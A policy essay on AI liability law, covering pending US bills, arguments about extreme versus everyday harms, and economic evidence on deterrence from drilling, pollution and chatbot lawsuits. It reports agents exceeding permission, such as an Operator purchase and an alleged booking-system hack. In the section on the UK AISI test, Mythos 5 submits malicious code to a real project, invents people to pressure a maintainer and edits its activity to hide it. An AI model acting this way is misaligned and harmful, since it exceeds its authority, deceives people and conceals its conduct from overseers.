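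| AI Agent Accountability Act | Attorneys general could sue developers and operators of AI agents to stop hacking; both could also owe damages | For developers, failing to take reasonable safeguards; for operators, knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Outsiders harmed by an AI agent could sue its developer | Still in draft | Draft released on October 7, 2026 |

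None of these has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), settling a question that American courts now decide case by case. A plaintiff could sue over an unsafe design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect that was present when the developer deployed the system. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill is partly based on a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, so it is less radical than its critics might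 expect.

The families in the biological attack would probably argue that the developer could have used a safer design, such as a second system that checked the model's answers. They would still have to prove that this design would have stopped the attacker. A claim that the developer failed to warn users would be useless, because the attacker wanted the model to be dangerous.

In the same week, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a separate bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, according to Reason (2025). If both bills passed, developers would have both safety duties and more liability, instead of accepting safety duties in return for less liability.

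Hawley's newer bill, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk reports that it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to people who operate AI agents. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. This standard is close to negligence, but executives could go to prison for violating it. Money judgments alone can't deter the head of a company that could never pay the damages, but the threat of prison can.

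The existing hacking law lets some victims sue, but it rules out claims for negligently designed software. Holding developers liable for missing safeguards would therefore be a substantial change. This change could help businesses recover financial losses, because the existing law counts revenue lost during an interruption of service. A company like Hugging Face would be an obvious plaintiff if a developer's models breached its systems. The change would not help the families in the biological attack. It would not help the investors in the market collapse either, because the trading agents did no hacking.

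Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would reach further, covering people who never bought the product. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when the developers' agents cause harm. The investors might benefit most, if the final text let them claim for purely financial losses. On the day Trahan released her draft, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

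The published descriptions of these three bills include no special rule for extreme harms. The same standard would apply to one death and to a million, so a developer would not escape liability because a disaster was larger. But the bills do nothing about losses too large for any developer to pay.

### What the federal safety bills would leave to state courts

Trahan also co-sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. The bill uses private inspectors much as Ball proposed, but makes inspection compulsory for the largest developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks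 enough for its models' benefits to outweigh them. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Developers would get no protection from liability in return. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But it would preserve laws that apply generally, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Negligence law applies generally, so the families could still sue. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said an earlier draft preserved "the common law in full".

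The status of a state law imposing strict liability only on AI developers would be less certain, because it wouldn't apply generally but also wouldn't require disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would probably challenge it, and a court would have to decide.

The FRONTIER Act could make the families' case easier to prove. Developers would have to keep unredacted copies of the inspection reports for at least five years. The public could not get these reports from the government through a freedom-of-information request, but the bill does not bar a court from ordering a developer to produce them. Like a developer's own safety records, the reports could help either side.

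The bill does shield licensed verifiers. Nobody could sue one over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs. Under that definition, which excludes even gross carelessness, the verifier must have acted for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk of harm that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

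Verifiers might refuse the work without some protection, since one missed flaw could cost billions, far more than their fees. But developers would hire and pay them, and the prospect of a lawsuit helps keep a paid inspector honest. The government could still revoke a careless verifier's licence. The vaccine law also has a compensation fund for people with serious injuries, whereas the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law, mentions none.

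Anthropic has written a competing bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of extreme harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

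The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Tort claims are not on that list, which fits Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield. But much would still depend on whether the final text expressly preserved state tort law. If it didn't, a developer that had passed its federal reviews could argue that a state jury had no power to demand more.

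## The case for leaving extreme harms out of AI agent policy

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), written for the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways to deal with harm from AI agents. Victims could sue under tort law, developers could get immunity in return for safeguards such as outside audits, or a fund could pay victims regardless of fault. The paper's examples are small. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about a discount. A customer-service bot at the software company Cursor invented a rule, and users cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on a dozen eggs without his permission.

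In footnote 22, Haykel sets aside financial meltdowns and CBRN threats and refers readers to Weil and Henson. He gives no reason, so the argument that follows is a reconstruction, and he might not accept all of it. Leaving extreme harms out of a policy report is a smaller step than leaving them out of a law.

### Why treat everyday harms separately

Everyday harms avoid most of the difficulties that extreme ones create for tort law, such as tracing a pathogen to a model or dividing up a bankrupt company's assets. Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada customer, knew which company had misled him, and the airline could easily pay. A Canadian tribunal ruled in his favour in February 2024, fifteen months after he used the airline's chatbot.

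Small harms also happen often enough for people to learn from them. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT in August 2026. With enough claims, an insurer can set a premium, a fund can set its payments, and courts can work out what a careful developer does. Haykel suggests no-fault pilot programmes in narrow areas, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents, and a federal system of incident reports to supply the missing data. People can't gain experience of pandemics from a pilot programme in the same way.

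For extreme harms, prevention matters far more than compensation. Ramakrishnan writes in footnote 24 that when a risk is as large as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm may plausibly outweigh justice between the two sides in a lawsuit. A refund would leave the reporter who paid for the eggs no worse off, but no payment could do that for the families in the biological attack.

Disagreement over catastrophes could also hold up reforms that don't depend on them, such as changes to American rules on shared blame. The reporter had logged Operator in to his grocery account, so OpenAI could argue that he was partly at fault. According to Haykel, a plaintiff who is even 1 percent at fault recovers nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia. Another 33 states bar the claim once the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. A legislature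 could write a fairer rule for people who use AI agents without deciding how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is.

Herbosch (2025) gives this approach some support in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, arguing that today's agents resemble ordinary products and that negligence and products liability can handle them with targeted changes. He adds that deeper reform may become necessary if AI keeps advancing rapidly. He was writing in December 2025, seven months before the breach at Hugging Face, so deeper reform may have become necessary sooner than he expected.

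### How well the premises hold up

Everyday harms fit tort law less well than Moffatt's case suggests. Most of Haykel's examples involve only lost money, which negligence law seldom covers. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the consumer has no negligence claim against the developer, for the same reason that most investors in the market collapse have none. If a court or legislature gave the consumer a claim, it would immediately have to decide whether the investors should have one too.

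Lawsuits also provide less guidance than their number suggests. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five suits over harm to teenagers, so no jury decided what reasonable care required. Courts have been slow to resolve lawsuits over driver-assistance software. Haykel reports that an American jury first held a manufacturer liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in August 2025, about six years after the crash.

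Small cases may also be a poor guide to extreme harms. Haykel notes that his examples mostly show errors and incompetence, whereas more capable agents may competently pursue the wrong goals or help people who intend harm. Even a large number of mistaken grocery orders would be very little evidence of whether a model can guide a terrorist through making a pathogen.

The premise about prevention is the most convincing, but it doesn't justify ignoring extreme harms in a liability law. Ramakrishnan wrote his footnote to explain why his article concentrates on reducing harm rather than on fairness between the parties. He would still apply negligence law to a biological catastrophe, alongside safety regulation. A legislature can reasonably leave extreme harms out of a bill on agents if another law deals with them, as laws in California, New York and Illinois do to some extent. Otherwise, developers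 face only ordinary tort rules, which deter poorly when the loss exceeds the developer's assets.

The evidence is mixed on whether bills pass more easily when they leave out extreme harms. In 2025 California gave people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which suggests that narrow bills on everyday harms can pass. But three states have passed laws on extreme risks, while the AI LEAD Act, a general products liability bill, has not passed Congress.

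Liability for ordinary injuries is controversial even on its own. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the 2025 version of SB 813, the certification bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill was later revived and signed by the governor on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By then it concerned "independent verification organizations", which a California Assembly analysis describes as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system does more than the law requires.

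### One failure at three sizes

A bigger problem for the exclusion is that nobody can tell in advance whether a failure will be everyday or extreme. Haykel himself observes that the failure behind the egg purchase might have allowed much larger misspending. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else to make room. An agent that would do this to a gym's booking system might also do it to a hospital's.

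Suppose a payment safeguard sometimes fails, and the size of the loss depends on how many people use the agent and which accounts they have connected. The proportions in this table are invented.

| Loss from one failure | Share of failures | Contribution to the average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | 99% | $29.70 |
| $30 million | 0.99% | $297,000 |
| $30 billion | 0.01% | $3 million |

The average failure costs about $3.3 million, and the rarest kind accounts for 91 percent of that. A better safeguard that cost $1 million per failure prevented would therefore be worthwhile for society. But a developer liable only for the two smaller losses would save less than $300,000 per failure prevented, so it would not buy the safeguard. If the $30 billion failure were a hundred times rarer, it would account for only 9 percent of the average loss, and ignoring it would do much less damage.

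The comparison between Haykel's three approaches also changes as the loss grows. Suppose a shopping agent has to ask before it spends money, and a faulty update disables that check. One customer gets $30 of groceries she didn't want. If the same thing happens to a million customers, they lose $30 million. If those customers have also connected their savings accounts, and fraudsters trick the agent into sending them $30,000 from each account, the loss is $30 billion, although the software fault is the same.

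This example assumes that the law lets customers sue over lost money, that they can prove their case, and that the developer has $10 billion to pay them. Haykel suggests that limited immunity could cap what a certified developer owes, and the example sets that cap at $100 million per failure. In the example, the no-fault fund holds $500 million and replaces lawsuits completely. The next table shows what each customer would receive, ignoring lawyers' fees.

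| | One customer loses $30 | A million customers lose $30 each | A million customers lose $30,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tort suits | Probably nothing, because suing costs more than $30 | $30 | $10,000 |
| Tort suits with a cap | Probably nothing | $30 | $100 |
| No-fault fund | $30 | $30 | $500 |

A legislator who considered only the two smaller losses would probably choose the fund and see no harm in the cap. But when the loss is $30 billion, ordinary tort suits pay each customer 20 times as much as the fund and 100 times as much as capped liability, and they give the developer the most to lose. Haykel says a cap would leave certified companies with some risk in proportion to the harm, but liability stops growing with the harm once it reaches the cap.

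Haykel offers two ways to combine a fund with lawsuits. The first is to let people sue if their losses pass a threshold, as some states with no-fault car insurance do for injuries. For example, anyone who lost more than $10,000 because of an agent could sue the developer. That would help the customers who lost their savings. But the threshold applies to each person separately, so if an agent took $30 from each of a billion people, none of them could sue, even though the total loss would again be $30 billion.

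The fund could instead pay victims first and then recover the money from the company responsible, as the federal oil spill fund does. This would keep the developer liable for harms of every size, up to the limit of its assets, and the customer who lost $30 would not need a lawyer.

Under the rules on shared blame, a small difference in a jury's finding can also decide much more money as the loss grows. If a jury in one of the 23 states with a 51 percent limit finds customers half to blame for connecting their savings accounts, they could claim $15 billion, but at 51 percent they could claim nothing. For the customer with the unwanted groceries, the same percentage point would change the claim by $15.

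### Rules that reach further than planned

A rule that legislators write for small harms also governs large ones unless they say otherwise. The 2025 version of SB 813, for example, would have given certified developers a defence that the Senate committee called an "immunity shield". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the only exception was for intentional misconduct. If the developer in the biological attack had been certified, the defence could have defeated the claims over all 2,000 deaths, even if the developer had been reckless. SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability for extreme harms because it did not mention the size of the harm, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have done so deliberately.

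SB 813 also shows that immunity is hard to discuss without discussing catastrophes. Haykel uses the bill as one of his two main examples of immunity in return for safeguards. He writes that developers would have earned certificates by showing that they had reduced serious risks, including catastrophic threats.

His other example is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), introduced in the U.S. Congress. It would protect developers from liability for errors that their systems make when doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and other licensed professionals use them. Developers would have to publish detailed documentation and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct, and the professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. In a statement from her office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025),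 the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, denied that it creates blanket immunity.

The protection has conditions, as the sponsor says, but they concern who uses the system and how the developer behaves, not how much people lose. Suppose 5,000 financial advisers rely on the same faulty model and their clients lose $30 billion. The average adviser would face claims of $6 million, which few could pay, while a developer that had met the conditions would owe nothing.

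Rules that help plaintiffs can spread in the same way. Herbosch suggests borrowing one from medical malpractice, where some courts, when nobody can tell whether a doctor's mistake caused the harm, award the total harm multiplied by the probability that it did. In the version of the biological attack where that probability was one third, the families would recover nothing under the usual rule but about $6.7 billion of their $20 billion under this one. If a legislature adopted the rule with medical chatbots in mind, it would also change the law on AI catastrophes, perhaps for the better, without debating them.

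### An attack that hurt nobody

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is especially hard to classify. In July 2026 AISI set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

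In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

In a further analysis published on October 23, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026). Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, compared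 with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

The behaviour was therefore repeatable, at least from that point in the test. How often it would happen elsewhere is less clear, because AISI studied only cybersecurity tasks and the public doesn't have access to these models with their filters off. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, like Mythos 5, carries out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations, and does so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

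The incident did less harm than the purchase of eggs. The maintainer lost some time but suffered no injury that negligence law recognises, and a no-fault fund would have had no loss to pay for. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the damage would have depended on how many people installed the software and what the code did to their computers. CrowdStrike's faulty update, which was an accident, cost companies an estimated $5.4 billion. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

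Neither a law that covered only everyday harms nor Weil's punitive damages would apply to a near miss, because nobody was harmed and so nobody has a claim. Investigation by public officials is more useful in these cases because it doesn't require an injured plaintiff. After the breach at Hugging Face, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios.

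### Where to draw the line

Legislators who want separate rules for extreme harms could define them by the size of the loss, the type of threat or the model's abilities, and each definition would cover a different set of cases.

| Case | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses? | CBRN weapon or cyberattack? | Model with dangerous abilities? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted groceries | No | No | Not necessarily |
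| $30 billion taken from savings accounts | Yes | Arguable | Not necessarily |
| Biological attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market collapse | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| AISI's test | No | Yes | Yes |

A threshold based on total losses is easy to understand, and a court can eventually measure those losses. But a developer can't use the threshold to decide which precautions to take, because the developer doesn't know in advance how large a failure will be. The threshold also makes each victim's rights depend on strangers' losses. A customer who lost $30,000 would not know which rules applied until somebody had added up everyone else's losses, which could take months.

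The type of threat is clearer from the start, and classifying harms this way works well for the biological attack. It works badly for financial losses, which can become enormous without a weapon or a crime. Cyberattacks are also too varied to treat alike, since the term covers both the fitness class case and an attack on a power grid.

A definition based on a model's abilities can apply before anyone gets hurt, so it suits duties to test and secure models. It is a poor guide to who should receive compensation. The most capable model can make a minor mistake, such as ordering the wrong groceries, and a weak model with access to a million users' bank accounts can lose $30 billion, because the size of a loss doesn't depend only on the model's abilities.

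A law that grants immunity or creates a no-fault fund could include a clause preserving every claim it doesn't mention. For example, a law could create a fund for unauthorised payments of up to $10,000 and state that customers who accept the money can still sue for the rest, and that nothing in the law limits claims for death or physical injury. Victims could then go to court without anyone first having to decide whether the event was extreme.

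Haykel describes a form of immunity that does part of this. It would protect a certified developer only from claims by customers who had chosen to use its agent, so outsiders, such as the families in the biological attack, could still sue. The customers who lost their savings could not, unless the law also limited the immunity to small losses.

Preserving other claims doesn't create any new rights, so most investors in the market collapse would still have no claim. It also makes immunity less valuable to developers, because a company that fears a $20 billion judgment has little reason to accept expensive audits in return for protection from $30 claims.

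## Does liability deter firms that could not pay? Evidence from other industries

A $20 billion judgment gives a developer a reason to be careful only if the developer expects to pay it. The judgment-proof formula therefore predicts that firms with few assets will take too little care. No AI catastrophe has happened that could test this prediction, but economists have tested it on oil drillers and polluting factories, some of which cause damage they can't afford to repair.

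### Texas makes its drillers buy cover

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator should plug it so that it doesn't leak into groundwater. An operator that has run out of money may walk away, leaving what regulators call an orphan well. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required operators to arrange cover for the cost of orphan wells. They could buy a bond, under which another company promised to pay the state if the operator didn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers base their prices on an operator's finances and safety record.

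Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law to study how firms behave when bankruptcy protects them less. Operators had to comply at their next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose a later deadline, and Boomhower could compare firms that already had cover with similar firms that didn't need it yet.

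Many small operators left the industry. The table gives the percentage that left in each year, counting from March.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

According to the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, the smallest four-fifths of firms also cut their output by about 5 percent as they became subject to the rule. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up.

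The environmental effects were large. The number of wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. The number of orphan wells per lease (the right to drill on a piece of land) fell by 65 percent overall and by 76 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter because small drillers committed fewer. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent.

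The blowout figure is less certain than the others because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies and had to use statewide totals from before and after the law. Blowouts fell 51 percent relative to neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such law. Texas changed several other drilling rules in the same two years, but they were mostly procedural and seem unlikely to explain the results.

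How much of the improvement came from insurers' scrutiny is less clear. According to a Texas Legislature bill analysis, until September 2004 some operators could pay the state a fee of 12.5 percent of the bond's value instead of buying the bond. The fee made drilling more expensive but gave insurers no reason to check those operators' wells. The worst operators also tended to quit, so the average would have improved even if the remaining operators had become no more careful.

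The law also did not solve the problem permanently. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). An operator's bond of $2 per foot of well may cover only an eighth of the plugging cost, which is now about $16 per foot. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, puts the total cost at $202 million. Compulsory cover leaves most of the judgment-proof problem in place when it is much smaller than the damage.

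Even so, Texas provides the best evidence in favour of compulsory insurance. Whether it applies to AI developers depends on how large the harm is relative to the firm's resources. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from one orphan well at $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to drinking water. The smallest fifth of Texas operators earned less than $27,000 a year, so one well could do more than four years' revenue in damage. For the largest fifth, which earned more than about $1 million a year, the same damage was at most 11 percent of annual revenue.

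A developer with $250 billion in assets is more like the large drillers if it faces the $20 billion claim from the biological attack, which is 8 percent of its assets. Compulsory insurance changed the large drillers' behaviour very little. If the attack killed a million people, the $10 trillion loss would be 40 times the developer's assets, leaving the developer in a worse position than most of the smallest drillers. This comparison is loose because it measures drillers by revenue and the developer by assets, but it suggests that requiring $20 billion of insurance would do little to change the richest developers' behaviour.

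### When a parent company stops being liable

Texas made small firms answer for more of the damage they caused, but the Supreme Court reduced some large firms' liability in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The case concerned the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts had held its parent company liable for having controlled the subsidiary, or merely for having been able to. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

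Suppose a subsidiary with $10 million in assets pollutes a site that costs $43 million to clean up, about the average for sites on the government's priority list. Before the ruling, a parent company in one of those courts' regions might have had to pay the remaining $33 million. Afterwards, it could usually leave others to pay it.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, examined how the ruling affected pollution, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of about three subsidiary plants each. They compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where courts had already protected parents. Many parents owned plants in both kinds of region, so Akey and Appel could compare plants under the same ownership. They also controlled for changes affecting particular chemicals.

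Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer production changes aimed at reducing pollution. The effect came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof formula predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Investors seem to have understood the stakes, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1 percent around the oral argument.

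After *Bestfoods* weakened liability, the plants took less care but did not produce more or hire more people. In Texas, by contrast, better cover reduced both carelessness and drilling. The difference matters for the argument between strict liability and negligence, because Weil's case for strict liability relies partly on its effect on how much of a risky activity companies undertake. Akey and Appel suggest that pollution controls are often a fixed cost, so they don't change the cost of making one more unit. Much of the cost of testing an AI model is also fixed, so liability might improve testing without much reducing how widely a developer sells the model. However, the study can't show whether strict liability works better than negligence, because Superfund liability was strict before and after the ruling.

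The results count against liability shields. The cleanup law stayed in force, yet protecting parent companies from part of the cost was enough to make their subsidiaries pollute more. But the increase was modest, at 5 to 9 percent. A company that cared only about liability would presumably have responded more strongly, so other pressures, including ordinary environmental regulation, must have accounted for much of the restraint. The study also measures pounds of routine waste, and companies know fairly well how much of that they produce, whereas a one-in-a-thousand disaster is easier to ignore.

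Two of the study's smaller findings may apply better to AI developers. Pollution rose most where the parent was already close to financial distress or had other environmental liabilities, and where executives' pay rewarded a volatile share price. A developer that spends heavily to keep up with rivals and pays its executives largely in shares and options could have both problems. That supports Ramakrishnan's proposal to make officers and directors personally liable.

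### Moving the danger to somebody else

A rich company can also respond to liability by giving dangerous work to a poor one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries where workers were exposed to substances that made them ill many years later. A small contractor might have closed by the time anyone sued. They found that tougher liability rules in the early 1970s coincided with substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering hazardous industries, and they took this as a sign that large firms were shifting the risk to small ones.

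That interpretation is plausible but not certain. Higher liability costs change prices and the most efficient company size, so small firms may enter a hazardous industry even if they can pay their debts in full. A count of new companies is not enough to establish why their founders started them or whether a larger company used to do the same work.

Other evidence is mixed. Akey and Appel cite research that associates strict liability with fewer environmental accidents. But economists found that in American states with strict liability, small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills. In Texas, an advocate for stricter oil rules told Oil & Gas Watch that ageing wells keep passing to smaller companies with fewer resources, some of which then fail to plug them.

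Oil tankers are the hardest case to interpret. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It raised the limits on shipowners' liability, made those limits easier to break, and left states free to impose unlimited liability. Shipowners and cargo owners began looking for ways to protect themselves as soon as they expected the change. Many tankers already belonged to companies that owned a single ship, which left victims little to collect if the ship sank.

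Large tanker spills in American waters nevertheless became much rarer. The same act required shipowners to prove they could pay for a spill, to prepare emergency plans and to replace single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones over the next 25 years. Spills also became rarer in much of the rest of the world. The decline is therefore encouraging for people who want to combine liability with regulation, but it doesn't show how much liability contributed.

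Small firms can take over the use of frontier models, as contractors took over hazardous factory work, but training those models costs too much for them. A developer could license its model to a start-up that sells autonomous trading agents, or publish the weights and let strangers build the risky products. Ringleb and Wiggins's findings therefore give some support to Trout's plan to make the developer alone liable for catastrophes, since a developer couldn't then escape liability by passing the work on. The comparison is limited because an occupational disease can take decades to appear, whereas a biological attack would become obvious within weeks, before most companies could dissolve.

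### Why AI is a harder test

These studies mostly concern harms that happen often. Texas insurers could look up a driller's past violations, and Boomhower could count blowouts every month for ten years. An insurer covering AI catastrophes has no such record, a problem cyber insurers also faced. An economist trying to find out whether the insurance worked would have no such record either.

Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, and a new liability rule halves that chance. The probability of ten years without a disaster rises from 61 percent to 78 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked, because that outcome is only about 1.3 times as likely under this rule as under one that did nothing. Researchers would have to measure precautions or near misses instead, and assume that these track the risk of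 disaster.

The rarity of disasters also removes a small incentive for safety that some drillers have. Trout cites the economist Randolph Beard's point that a firm heading for bankruptcy can spend money on safety that its victims would otherwise take. If a firm has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost it everything, a dollar spent on safety costs it only 90 cents on average, because it would have lost the dollar anyway in one case out of ten. If the chance is one in 100,000, the discount is a thousandth of a cent. Poor firms facing frequent accidents may therefore be more careful than the simple formula predicts, but a developer facing a rare catastrophe has almost none of this incentive.

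Secured loans could further weaken liability's deterrent effect. Boomhower assumes that a driller can't give a bank first claim on its assets, ahead of the people it harms, because otherwise it could escape liability by borrowing against everything it owned. This is a fair assumption in Texas, where the state's claim for cleanup costs ranks ahead of secured loans. People injured by an AI system would normally rank behind secured lenders. If a developer owned $60 billion of data centres and had borrowed $50 billion against them, victims could recover at most $10 billion from those buildings. A legislature could rank victims ahead of secured lenders, which would increase what the developer had at stake without anyone having to sell it insurance.

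Competition is the other large difference. When Texas drove careless drillers out, better ones took over their wells. If liability made one AI developer more cautious, its rivals might release their models first. Trout expects this race to encourage safety work that customers notice, such as stopping a model from making up facts, because it increases sales. But preventing a rare catastrophe attracts few customers. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should have more priority. This is some evidence of neglect, though researchers in most fields would probably want more attention for their own work.

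### What chatbot companies did after families sued

AI companies have begun to face lawsuits, and some have changed their products. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The company and Google agreed to settle her suit and others in January 2026, on terms they did not publish. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and several more families sued that November.

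Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of the model their son used to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. A complaint filed that December alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. No court has found these allegations to be true. If they are true, the prospect of liability did not deter OpenAI from cutting safety testing short to launch a day before Google, at least before anyone had sued.

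The companies made changes soon after the suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now have safeguards to detect strong signs of a user's mental distress.

It is hard to tell whether the lawsuits made the companies act, because much else happened in the same months. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testified to the Senate. California was writing its own law on them. The deaths themselves might have persuaded the companies to act even if no one had sued. Meta announced new limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers in August 2025, after a news investigation of its internal rules and a senator's inquiry.

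Akey and Appel could separate the effect of a court ruling from other influences because the ruling changed the law in only some regions. No such comparison exists for chatbots, because every large company sells to the whole country, faces the same fifty sets of state law and can read the complaints against its rivals. A company that nobody has sued might add parental controls because it fears a lawsuit, because regulators are pressing it or because it is copying its rivals.

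At most, the chatbot cases show that developers can move quickly when a harm is visible and the remedy is fairly cheap. This modestly supports the view that liability should start with everyday harms and leave catastrophes to other laws. The cases are much weaker evidence about the biological attack, where a developer might need to hold back a profitable model to prevent something that had never happened.

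### Does bad publicity deter more than damages?

The families' suits may have hurt the companies more through bad publicity than through settlements. Ramakrishnan cites, among other evidence that reputation is the stronger deterrent, a 1993 study of companies accused of fraud by the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott. The accused companies' share prices fell by far more than fines and legal costs could explain, and Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the difference to lost reputation.

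Fraud may be a special case. When the same two economists and Eric Wehrly studied environmental violations in 2005, they found that companies' stock market losses were about as large as their legal penalties, which suggests little damage to reputation. This is probably because customers avoid a supplier that might cheat them, but a factory's customers usually live nowhere near its waste. Akey and Appel also cite work by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who argue that companies can be well aware of their liability for pollution and still pollute.

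Chatbot suicides are closer to fraud in this respect, since the victims used the product and worried parents can cancel a subscription. The victims of the biological attack would be strangers to the developer. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would still make a company notorious, and the company could lose customers, staff, investors and government contracts. But Trout reports theoretical work in which reputation becomes a weaker incentive as more companies compete or their products become more alike. Both could happen in AI as more developers catch up with the leaders.

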